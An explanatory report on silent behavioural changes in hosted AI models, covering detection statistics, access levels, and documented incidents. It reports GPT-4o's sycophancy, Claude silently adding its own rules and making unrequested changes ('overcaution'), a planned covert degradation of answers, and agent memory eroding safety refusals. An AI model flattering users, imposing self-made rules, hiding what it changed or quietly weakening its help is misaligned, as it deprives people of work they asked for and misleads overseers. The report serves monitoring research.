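# Silent behavioural change in AI models: why a model's insides are hard to inspect, and what monitoring can show without update logs

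## What is silent behavioural change, and who is in a position to see it?

A large language model is a program that answers a question by extending the text, one word or part of a word at a time. Most people and firms use these models over the internet. They send text to an address, called an API endpoint, and receive text back from a model running on the provider's computers. The provider can replace what runs there without changing the address. Silent behavioural change occurs when the answers then start to differ and nobody tells the people who rely on them.

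Many providers sell endpoints tied to a named version of a model, which customers take as a sign of stability. Developers build products on that stability, and researchers need it to repeat their experiments. Regulators who have assessed a model assume that the endpoint still serves it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that none of these groups has a practical way to check whether the model has changed.

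### How a language model produces an answer

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they stay fixed until someone changes them. To process text, the model performs a long series of multiplications and additions with those weights. The intermediate results are called activations, and they differ for every input.

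At the end of this calculation the model compares the activations at the last position in the text with a stored list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The closer the match, the higher the token's score. A formula called the softmax then turns scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting outside the weights that controls how random the choice of the next token is. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) applies the formula to a customer-support assistant with four possible next steps, each simplified to a single token. The scores are the same in every row below.

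| Temperature | Look up order (score 2.5) | Escalate (1.35) | Ask a question (1.0) | Deny request (−1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token instead. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, one different draw can change the rest of the answer. Some providers also return the logarithms of these probabilities, called log probabilities. At temperature 1, they are about −0.45 for looking up the order and −3.95 for denying the request.

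Two changes to the example show why behaviour and weights need separate names. If further training raises the score for denial from −1 to 0, the probability of a denial at temperature 1 rises from 1.9% to 5.1%, but at temperature zero the assistant still looks up the order. If the weights instead stay the same and the temperature rises from 1 to 2, the probability of a denial rises to 7.9%, a larger increase than the retraining produced.

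### The layers of a deployed system

Many things besides temperature affect an answer. The provider may fine-tune the model, which alters its weights through further training. It may also serve a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run. The serving software and the chips also matter because they can change the order in which numbers are added. Computers round as they add, so a different order can change the last digits of a token's score and reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens.

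Routing decides which model gets a question. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5 launched as a fast model and a slower reasoning model with a router between them. OpenAI kept training the router on users' reactions, and smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. A person could therefore get a different model in the afternoon than in the morning, even if no model's weights had changed. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported when GPT-5.4 was current that OpenAI had made automatic switching in ChatGPT optional. Routing remains common elsewhere. In *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026), GitHub announced a mode that picks among models from several companies, and warned that the selection will change over time. Copilot users can hover over a reply to see which model wrote it.

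The customer often controls the outer layers. A firm that builds a chatbot on someone else's model writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that go before the user's text. It connects tools, such as a search of its order database, and may add a memory or a store of documents. It can also influence routing. OpenAI, for example, gives organisations on its enterprise plan a setting that redirects requests from the automatic router to a smaller reasoning model. The chatbot's answers may therefore change even when the model's provider has changed nothing.

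### What counts as a change

A system's behaviour is the probability of each possible output given each possible input, p(output | input). Behaviour has changed between two dates if any of these probabilities differ. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) use this framing in *Model Equality Testing*. They collect answers to the same prompts from a reference, P, and from the endpoint under test, Q, and test whether P and Q are the same distribution. The reference can be a model with public weights or the same endpoint at an earlier time.

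On this definition, two different answers to the same question are not evidence of change, since a single unchanged distribution can produce both. It is also impossible to confirm that behaviour is the same everywhere, because there are too many possible answers to check. Llama 3, an openly published model, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the number of possible 250-token answers to a single prompt has more than 1,270 digits. Any real test compares samples of answers to a chosen set of prompts, so it misses a change that affects only other prompts.

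*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) formally defines change as a difference in the model's parameters (its weights) rather than its outputs. But its method observes only output tokens, and the changes it aims to catch include altered system prompts and misdirected requests. Defining change by outputs suits that purpose better, and it also suits users, who interact with the whole system.

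We still have to settle what counts as the input. When a customer sends one sentence asking about a refund, the model receives it along with the system prompt, the retrieved policy and the contents of an order record. If the shop rewrites the policy, p(output | customer's sentence) changes while p(output | everything the model received) does not. Here, the system includes everything between the person's message and the reply, so a change in replies caused by the new policy counts as behavioural change.

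Some of these changes are announced. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) told subscribers that a model would become more reliable with facts and more focused while keeping its name. But an announced change is still effectively silent for a developer who doesn't see the announcement. One of the endpoint changes that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detected turned out to be in the provider's public changelog, which recorded that requests for one model now went to an entirely different one.

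Other changes come with no announcement. A provider may choose not to make one, or may not know that anything has changed, for example when a fault in the serving software degrades the answers.

An assistant's answers can also drift when no one has edited the weights, the prompt or the code, because the conditions around them change. The order database fills up, the assistant's memory grows, and the date advances. Traffic can matter too. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traced varying answers at temperature zero to the number of requests that a server was processing together. No update log would contain an entry for any of these changes.

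### Who can see what

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies auditors' access to a model as black-box (sending inputs and reading outputs), white-box (reading the weights and activations, and fine-tuning the model) or grey-box, which covers the levels in between. It also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results. This last kind is useful for studying silent change because someone with a complete copy of the weights may still not know when or why they were altered.

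| Position | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| User | Outputs, sometimes log probabilities | Weights, system prompt, records of changes |
| Firm deploying another company's model | Its own system prompt, logs, documents and tool records | Weights, the provider's records |
| Provider | Weights, activations, training data, its own records | Often the deploying firm's documents and tools |
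| Outside auditor or regulator | Outputs, plus whatever the provider agrees or has to show | Varies from case to case |

Log probabilities are the most useful extra information an ordinary user can get, because each reply then includes several exact numbers as well as one randomly drawn token. But many endpoints don't return them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent a request to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from more than 60 providers. Of the 710 that replied, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most probable tokens.

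Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine a financial firm whose assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can search its logs and replay conversations through the parts of the system it controls, but it cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. A regulator sees the harmful answers and has to infer the cause from them, with much lower confidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the firm's position "grey-box", but other writers use that term for access to log probabilities, so a reader cannot tell from the label alone what an investigator had. In practice access is even less complete, and quite possibly nobody holds all the evidence.

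An auditor's access depends on negotiation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access, from outputs with minimal information up to full access to the model's internals. They report that evaluators often get only the lowest level, and only for days. They also recommend continued access to a model after its successor has replaced it, so that others can repeat an evaluation. Detecting change also requires the old version, or at least a stock of its answers, for comparison. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) asks for company records as well, including incident reports and decision logs.

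### Four questions about one chatbot

Suppose a shop's support chatbot refused 2% of refund requests in December and 5% in January. The manager wants to know what happened, which involves four separate questions.

A shop's chatbot may start refusing a larger share of requests even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Suppose it refuses 1% of requests about recent purchases and 21% of requests about purchases more than a month old. In December, requests about old purchases made up 5% of the total, so the overall refusal rate was 2%. In January, after the holidays, they made up 20%, and the rate rose to 5%. Only the mix of requests changed. To rule out this explanation, the shop has to send the chatbot the same set of requests in both months.

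*What changed?* Suppose the shop did so and refusals rose on the fixed set too. The staff read the answers and find that the additional refusals all concern requests without an order number. They can describe the change this way from the outputs alone.

The provider may have fine-tuned the model or replaced it with a quantized copy. A router may have started sending short messages to a smaller model. An employee of the shop may have added a line to the system prompt and forgotten about it. Any of these changes could produce the same refusals. Casper and colleagues count this ambiguity among the basic limits of black-box access, which prevents an auditor from studying a system's components separately. The shop can check its own prompt history, but it needs the provider to check the other explanations.

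*Does it matter?* That depends on what the chatbot is for, so no amount of access to the model can settle it. The shop may be pleased if most requests without an order number are attempts at fraud, but it will not be if they come mainly from elderly customers who have lost the receipt. A test can take the answer into account once someone has supplied it. The test in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) scores each output for one property, such as toxicity, and lets the auditor set a tolerance. It looks for evidence that the distribution of scores has moved by more than that amount, so a change in wording that does not affect the scores does not trigger it.

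### False alarms, missed changes and AUC

Chance makes even the first of these questions harder to answer. Suppose the shop knows from long experience that the chatbot refuses 2% of a fixed set of requests. Each month it sends 100 of them and treats five or more refusals as a sign of change. If nothing has changed, it will still get a false alarm, with five or more refusals, about one month in twenty. If the true rate has risen to 5%, the shop will see four or fewer refusals, and so miss the change, 44% of the time. With 1,000 requests and a threshold of 30 refusals, false alarms fall to about 2% and missed changes to well under 1%, at ten times the cost.

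Often neither rate is known beforehand. In that case, a two-sample test can compare a batch of earlier answers with a batch of later ones and flag a change when they differ by more than chance would plausibly explain. The person running the test chooses what false alarm rate to accept, commonly 5%. That rate is tolerable for a monthly check, but an hourly check would raise about 438 false alarms a year on a system that never changed.

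A lower threshold catches more changes but raises more false alarms, so a detector has no single error rate. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, which covers all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen changed system than to a randomly chosen unchanged one, with ties counting as half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The shop's count of refusals in 100 requests has an AUC of 0.88 for a rise from 2% to 5%, even though the same test missed that change 44% of the time. An AUC also depends on which changes the researchers tried, so a detector that has an AUC of 0.9 on heavily altered models may do little better than chance on slightly altered ones.

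## Which unannounced changes have been documented, and how did they come to light?

Outsiders know about real silent changes mostly from the companies that made them. Between April 2025 and June 2026, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic published explanations of five incidents in which their products' answers had changed and users either did not know or did not know why. The causes ranged from retrained weights to a few lines in a system prompt. In November 2026, some users accused Anthropic of deliberately making its models sabotage research, which the company denies.

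### Two changes that everyone could see

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, with a newly trained version. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged rash decisions, a pattern called sycophancy. The news article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an exchange from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

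OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version reached all users on the Friday. By Sunday, early usage and complaints had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The April update changed the model's weights. In one stage of training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them using several reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes favour answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together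 they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new version, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy, and none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the new version.

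The A/B test was a poor check on this problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also just used as a training reward. A model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well on both the training reward and the test.

OpenAI left the update unannounced because it expected the effect to be subtle. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all under the same name. It has since promised to explain even small updates, and to block launches over behaviour or personality problems even when A/B tests look good.

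Less than three weeks later, a much smaller edit had an equally visible effect. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up alleged violence against white people in South Africa in its public replies on the social network X. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI attributed this to an unauthorized change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

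xAI did have a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It was also the second such case that year. In February, Grok had briefly censored certain sources, and xAI had blamed that on an unauthorized change too. After the May incident, the company promised stricter review and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and it began publishing the system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Publication lets outsiders compare one version of the prompt with the next, but it did not end the trouble. The Decoder (2025) followed the story through a later round of racist replies, after which xAI reversed further prompt changes.

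### Faults that reached only some users

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic could not at first tell these reports from the complaints it always receives, and opened an investigation only in late August. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September, attributed the problems to three separate faults in the software that served the models.

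The first began on 5 August, when a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic among its servers made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users could get repeated poor answers while most people noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, although the fix took longer to reach some cloud platforms.

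A second fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. For example, a reply to a question in English might have a Thai word in the middle. The fault affected two Opus models for three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight.

The third fault was harder to find. To choose the next token, the software first picks out the most probable candidates. On Google's TPU chips, some parts of this calculation used more digits than others, so they could rank different tokens first, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had worked around one form of this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a different bug that the workaround had hidden, in a fast, approximate method for finding the top tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but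 only for certain numbers of simultaneous requests and certain model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could make the bug appear or disappear. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on two other models.

Anthropic's benchmarks did not detect the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a routine traffic change that Anthropic had made that day.

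Customers waited more than a month for any explanation of the longest fault. In *Anthropic status*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the notices Anthropic had posted by 9 September, which described the affected share of Sonnet 4 requests as "a small percentage". Anthropic disclosed the 16% figure only in the postmortem. It denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load.

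The following spring, Claude Code users complained for about six weeks before Anthropic identified the causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again described three, all in the product built around the model. The weights did not change, and developers who called the models directly through the API were unaffected.

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. At high, the model sometimes thought so long that the program appeared to have frozen. A message in the product explained the change, so it was not entirely silent. But most users kept the new default, and many of them found Claude less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

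The second cause was a bug in a change meant to make old sessions cheaper to resume. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made a particular edit. From 26 March, the program was supposed to delete old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude continued working without the reasons for what it had already done, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices. The bug was fixed on 10 April.

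On 16 April, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited the text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss. The company later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

| Dates in 2026 | Lower default effort | Reasoning repeatedly deleted | Brevity instruction |
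|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7–9 April | No | Yes | No |
| 10–15 April | No | No | No |
| 16–19 April | No | No | Yes |

Few users would have seen this sequence clearly. A developer who chose high effort by hand avoided the first problem, and one who never left a session idle for an hour avoided the second. Someone who kept the default effort setting and left sessions idle for longer had both problems at once for nearly two weeks. The brevity instruction arrived on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, which was the obvious thing to blame for any difference. Users complained that the product had become worse at different times and in different ways, and any one of the three explanations would have left many complaints unexplained.

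Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the problems too. Many of them used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the deletion bug in most sessions. Human and automated code reviews had already missed the bug. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its models to review, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

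Outsiders could detect some of the change from logs alone. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had moved from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the symptoms in this audit closely matched the three causes Anthropic gave, although Anthropic's postmortem did not confirm every claim.

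In its first public replies, the company had named only some of the causes. In mid-April, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had pointed to the lower effort setting and to an earlier feature that lets the model decide how much to reason. The company published the full list of causes on 23 April. Users on Reddit still complained that Claude Code was handing tasks to the smaller Haiku model more often than they expected, which they could see only in detailed logs. The company did not address this in the postmortem.

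### Safeguards that Anthropic hid on purpose

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document describing the model and its safety tests. In one paragraph, the company disclosed that it would weaken the model's answers to requests about frontier model development, such as building the systems used to train large models or designing AI chips, and that this would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic has since revised the card, but Willison (2026) quoted the original passage at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* and credited Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it.

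The passage listed three methods Anthropic could use. It could modify the prompt before the model read it. It could add steering vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers, to the model's activations to push its answers in some direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Anthropic estimated that these methods would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

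A customer who had read the card would therefore have known that some answers were deliberately weaker, but not which ones. For other sensitive subjects, including biology and cybersecurity, Fable 5 openly passed the request to a less capable model.

Anthropic's main reason was the danger of speeding up AI development. Its revised *System Card* (2026) describes a concern that Claude would help other developers build systems as risky as Anthropic's own without comparable safeguards. The company's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, and Anthropic argued that technical enforcement would stop the people most willing to ignore those terms.

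*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement on why it hid the safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, with few false positives.

The backlash began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports several different objections. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling" and the policy anti-science. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that the policy would not even slow progress at the frontier, because Anthropic could still use its best model for its own research while holding others back. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the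 policy strengthened the case that labs use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had worked on AI for science at Anthropic, feared for medical research that involves AI.

On 10 June, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguards visible. It would now openly send flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8 or, for requests made through the API, give a reason for the refusal. This addressed the complaint about secrecy but not those about the restriction itself, which Willison wanted Anthropic to drop. The company kept it, citing its terms of service and national security. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, quoted a spokesperson who did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their AI chips.

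### The sabotage accusations of November 2026

Five months later, the memory of those two days made a different set of complaints more believable. On 24 November, Pietro Schirano, an entrepreneur and former Anthropic contractor, wrote on X that Claude models try to sabotage machine learning research "at every stage". Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating service, complained that Claude had quietly added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and had sabotaged a model for estimating IQ. Astropulse, a developer, compared a model that Claude had trained for 24,000 steps with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for 4,000, as KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) recounted.

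Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, denied that the company trained Claude to sabotage work or weakened its answers about AI research while serving the model. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) quotes posts in which Arbus attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made for itself during a long task. Kozloski's account fits this description reasonably well. Kozloski reported that Claude agreed to include the racial preferences, later removed them under a rule of its own, and did not say it had done so.

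Anthropic's launch post for Claude Fable 5.2 also disclosed a real limit. The company had held back certain research skills during training, including improving the architecture of language models and the low-level code that runs on AI chips. In those areas, Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of the older Opus 5.5. A researcher who found Claude disappointing at such work may have been right, but the limit had been made public and was trained into the model's weights.

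In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Drew Breunig (2026) reported seeing screenshots and stories from the accusers, but no complete logs or repeatable experiments. Several accusers had also confronted Claude and obtained a confession. Breunig replied that a model will almost always apologise to an angry user, even for good work, and that anyone can check this by pretending to be displeased. If Claude would confess whether or not it had sabotaged anything, its confession is not evidence either way.

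Breunig had also seen Claude make unrequested changes. During a series of experiments, a passing remark could lead it to alter several variables in the next run without saying so. Instructions to change one thing at a time largely solved the problem. Models from other companies also made unrequested changes, including some with their guardrails removed, so Anthropic's restrictions probably didn't cause this behaviour. This is one developer's experience, but a more formal check also weakened the accusation. When Xinya Du corrected an experiment on the alleged sabotage, the gap shrank to 7%, which was not statistically significant, according to Huxiu's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026).

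None of this rules out sabotage in a particular project, but the published complaints compare Claude's answers with those of rival models or with what the user wanted, not with Claude's own earlier answers.

### How the changes came to light

In four of the five confirmed incidents, people outside the company saw the effects before the company explained them. The explanation seems to have come sooner when more people were seeing the same thing. Everyone on X could read Grok's replies, and xAI explained them within two days. The sycophantic GPT-4o went to all ChatGPT users, and OpenAI published a detailed account eight days after the rollout began. Anthropic took about six weeks in 2025 and 50 days in 2026 to fully explain faults that affected only some requests or sessions.

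Users could report symptoms, but it took an internal investigation to find each cause. Anthropic's own tests had failed to reproduce the Claude Code faults, and the company credited people who had posted specific, reproducible examples with making it possible to find those faults.

Fable 5 is the exception, because people protested mainly about a paragraph in the system card rather than about visibly worse answers. Without that paragraph, the restriction might have gone unnoticed for a long time, since it affected only 0.03% of traffic and ordinary test prompts would rarely have triggered it. Statistical monitoring by outsiders did not uncover any of the five incidents, although it has caught changes at other endpoints. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent changes that annoyed many people or that a company chose to disclose.

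## Can behaviour shift when no component has been changed?

In every confirmed incident of 2025 and 2026, someone at the company had changed the weights, the serving software, a default setting or a prompt. A system can also start to behave differently when nobody has changed anything, because much of the model's input comes from the conversation so far or from notes the system has saved, and these change all the time. Sometimes the model answers exactly as before, but the questions, the right answers or the people judging its answers have changed.

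### Long conversations

A language model processes the whole conversation again for each reply, because it keeps no record of its own between turns. A 200-word system prompt may be most of the input at the first turn, but it is only about 1% after 20,000 words of conversation.

Early chat models quickly drifted from their instructions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that when Li and colleagues had Llama 2 70B talk to itself in 2024, it drifted significantly from its assigned character within eight rounds. Li and colleagues suspected a cause that *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes as attention decay. Attention is the part of the model's calculation that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one, and the system prompt's share of it shrinks as more text is added.

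Newer models resist this much better, at least when the task is to keep to a goal. For *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues built a stock-trading simulation in which the system prompt gives an agent one goal and later messages push it towards another. (An agent is a model that software allows to act in steps, using tools.) In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues told agents to maximise profit, then put them under pressure from simulated news and stakeholders to cut emissions. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted towards cutting emissions, while all the newer models kept to the profit goal, apart from minor fluctuations.

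Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, generally continued the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the trading experiments. An ambiguous prompt caused part of the failure. GPT-5-mini drifted when the instructions did not say that it had to reinvest money already in the wrong stocks, and stopped drifting when they did. But the same model with the same system prompt still behaved differently depending on which model's transcript it continued, which matters for products that switch models mid-conversation.

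Ordinary reading and discussion can also change a model's answers. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, gave them a task, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated position shifted in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9%. Grok 4 shifted on 27.2% of political questions after reading long texts on the subject. The reading result is closer to a silent change, because nobody was trying to persuade the model and a user would have less reason to expect a shift.

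Geng and colleagues also measured actions, by having the models choose between tools that implied one position or the other. After doing its own web research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated positions but 9.9% of its actions. Checking for drift by asking the model its opinion would have missed most of the change in its actions.

Performance can also depend on whether a user explains a task all at once or over several turns. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared the two on the same tasks, using a simulated user. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the explanation was spread over several turns. The models' best attempts got somewhat worse, but mainly the models became less reliable. The models guessed at missing details early on and kept relying on those guesses after the user had supplied the facts.

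### The assistant axis

These experiments measure outputs, but Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, in *The Assistant Axis*. They had each model play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average activations for each one. They then subtracted the average for the characters from the average for the model's normal helpful manner. This gave a direction in the space of activations, which they call the assistant axis. A reply's position along it indicates how closely the model is keeping to its usual character.

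Lu and colleagues used other AI models to play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns each. The tested models stayed within their usual range when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. This happened with all three tested models and all three simulated users.

The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. The drift was therefore not simply a matter of conversation length, and a model that has drifted can return to its usual range. In one conversation, Lu and colleagues instructed Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice for several turns. After a series of ordinary how-to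 questions, it had returned to its usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

A model's position on the axis is also moderately correlated with how often it gives harmful answers. The researchers put a model in one of the 275 roles for a first reply, then asked it a harmful question. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

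To test whether the drift causes harm, Lu and colleagues stopped it from going past a limit, a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the model, v is the axis, scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. The formula raises any position below τ to τ and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if τ is 10 and the position is 7, it adds three units of v. Capping several layers at once cut harmful answers to role-playing attacks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. It also helped in replays of a few troubling conversations. In one, the uncapped Qwen had told a user whose family was worried about them, "You're touching the edges of something real."

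No real users took part, and the three models were neither frontier models nor trained to reason at length, so the size of the effect in current products is unknown. Other evidence suggests that drift within a conversation has a limit. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) cites modelling work in which drift settled at a stable level. In its own experiments, models under pressure got no worse at keeping to fixed constraints after the second turn.

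### Notes that an agent writes for itself

A new conversation starts without the contents of the old one, but many agents have a memory, which is software that saves notes from past tasks and adds the relevant ones to the input for later tasks. In the Claude Code fault of spring 2026, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning, whereas in the studies below the memory worked as designed and the agents' behaviour still changed.

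In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B solve programming problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it learned. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4% when its own notes were included in the input. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because it often neither refused nor produced working code.

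In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, along with the feedback each case had received. The models often copied whatever had earned good feedback, even when it did not suit the new case. A medical assistant that had been praised for calming patients told someone with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro put past success ahead of the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the records, none of the seven models did so in any case. The researchers wrote these 40 cases by hand to provoke this behaviour, so the percentages are weak evidence of how common it is.

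The change can be abrupt. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and asked the agent ten test questions every ten rounds. It was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The logs showed that shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Ten questions are a coarse measure, but the logs suggest a specific cause.

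Longer inputs can affect a model regardless of their content, so the notes might have done harm merely by making the input longer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents saved experience only from harmless tasks, then faced harmful requests in a web browser. For comparison, the researchers removed the saved experience and padded the system prompt to the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

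| Model | No experience | With experience | Padding of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Padding made little difference, so the content of the notes caused the change. Zhao and colleagues read the cases that had turned unsafe and found that the notes mostly described how to complete a task and rarely when to stop. Adding notes about past refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse some harmless requests. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that content mattered. Memories that expressed a biased preference led agents to choose worse tool settings, while neutral memories had much less effect.

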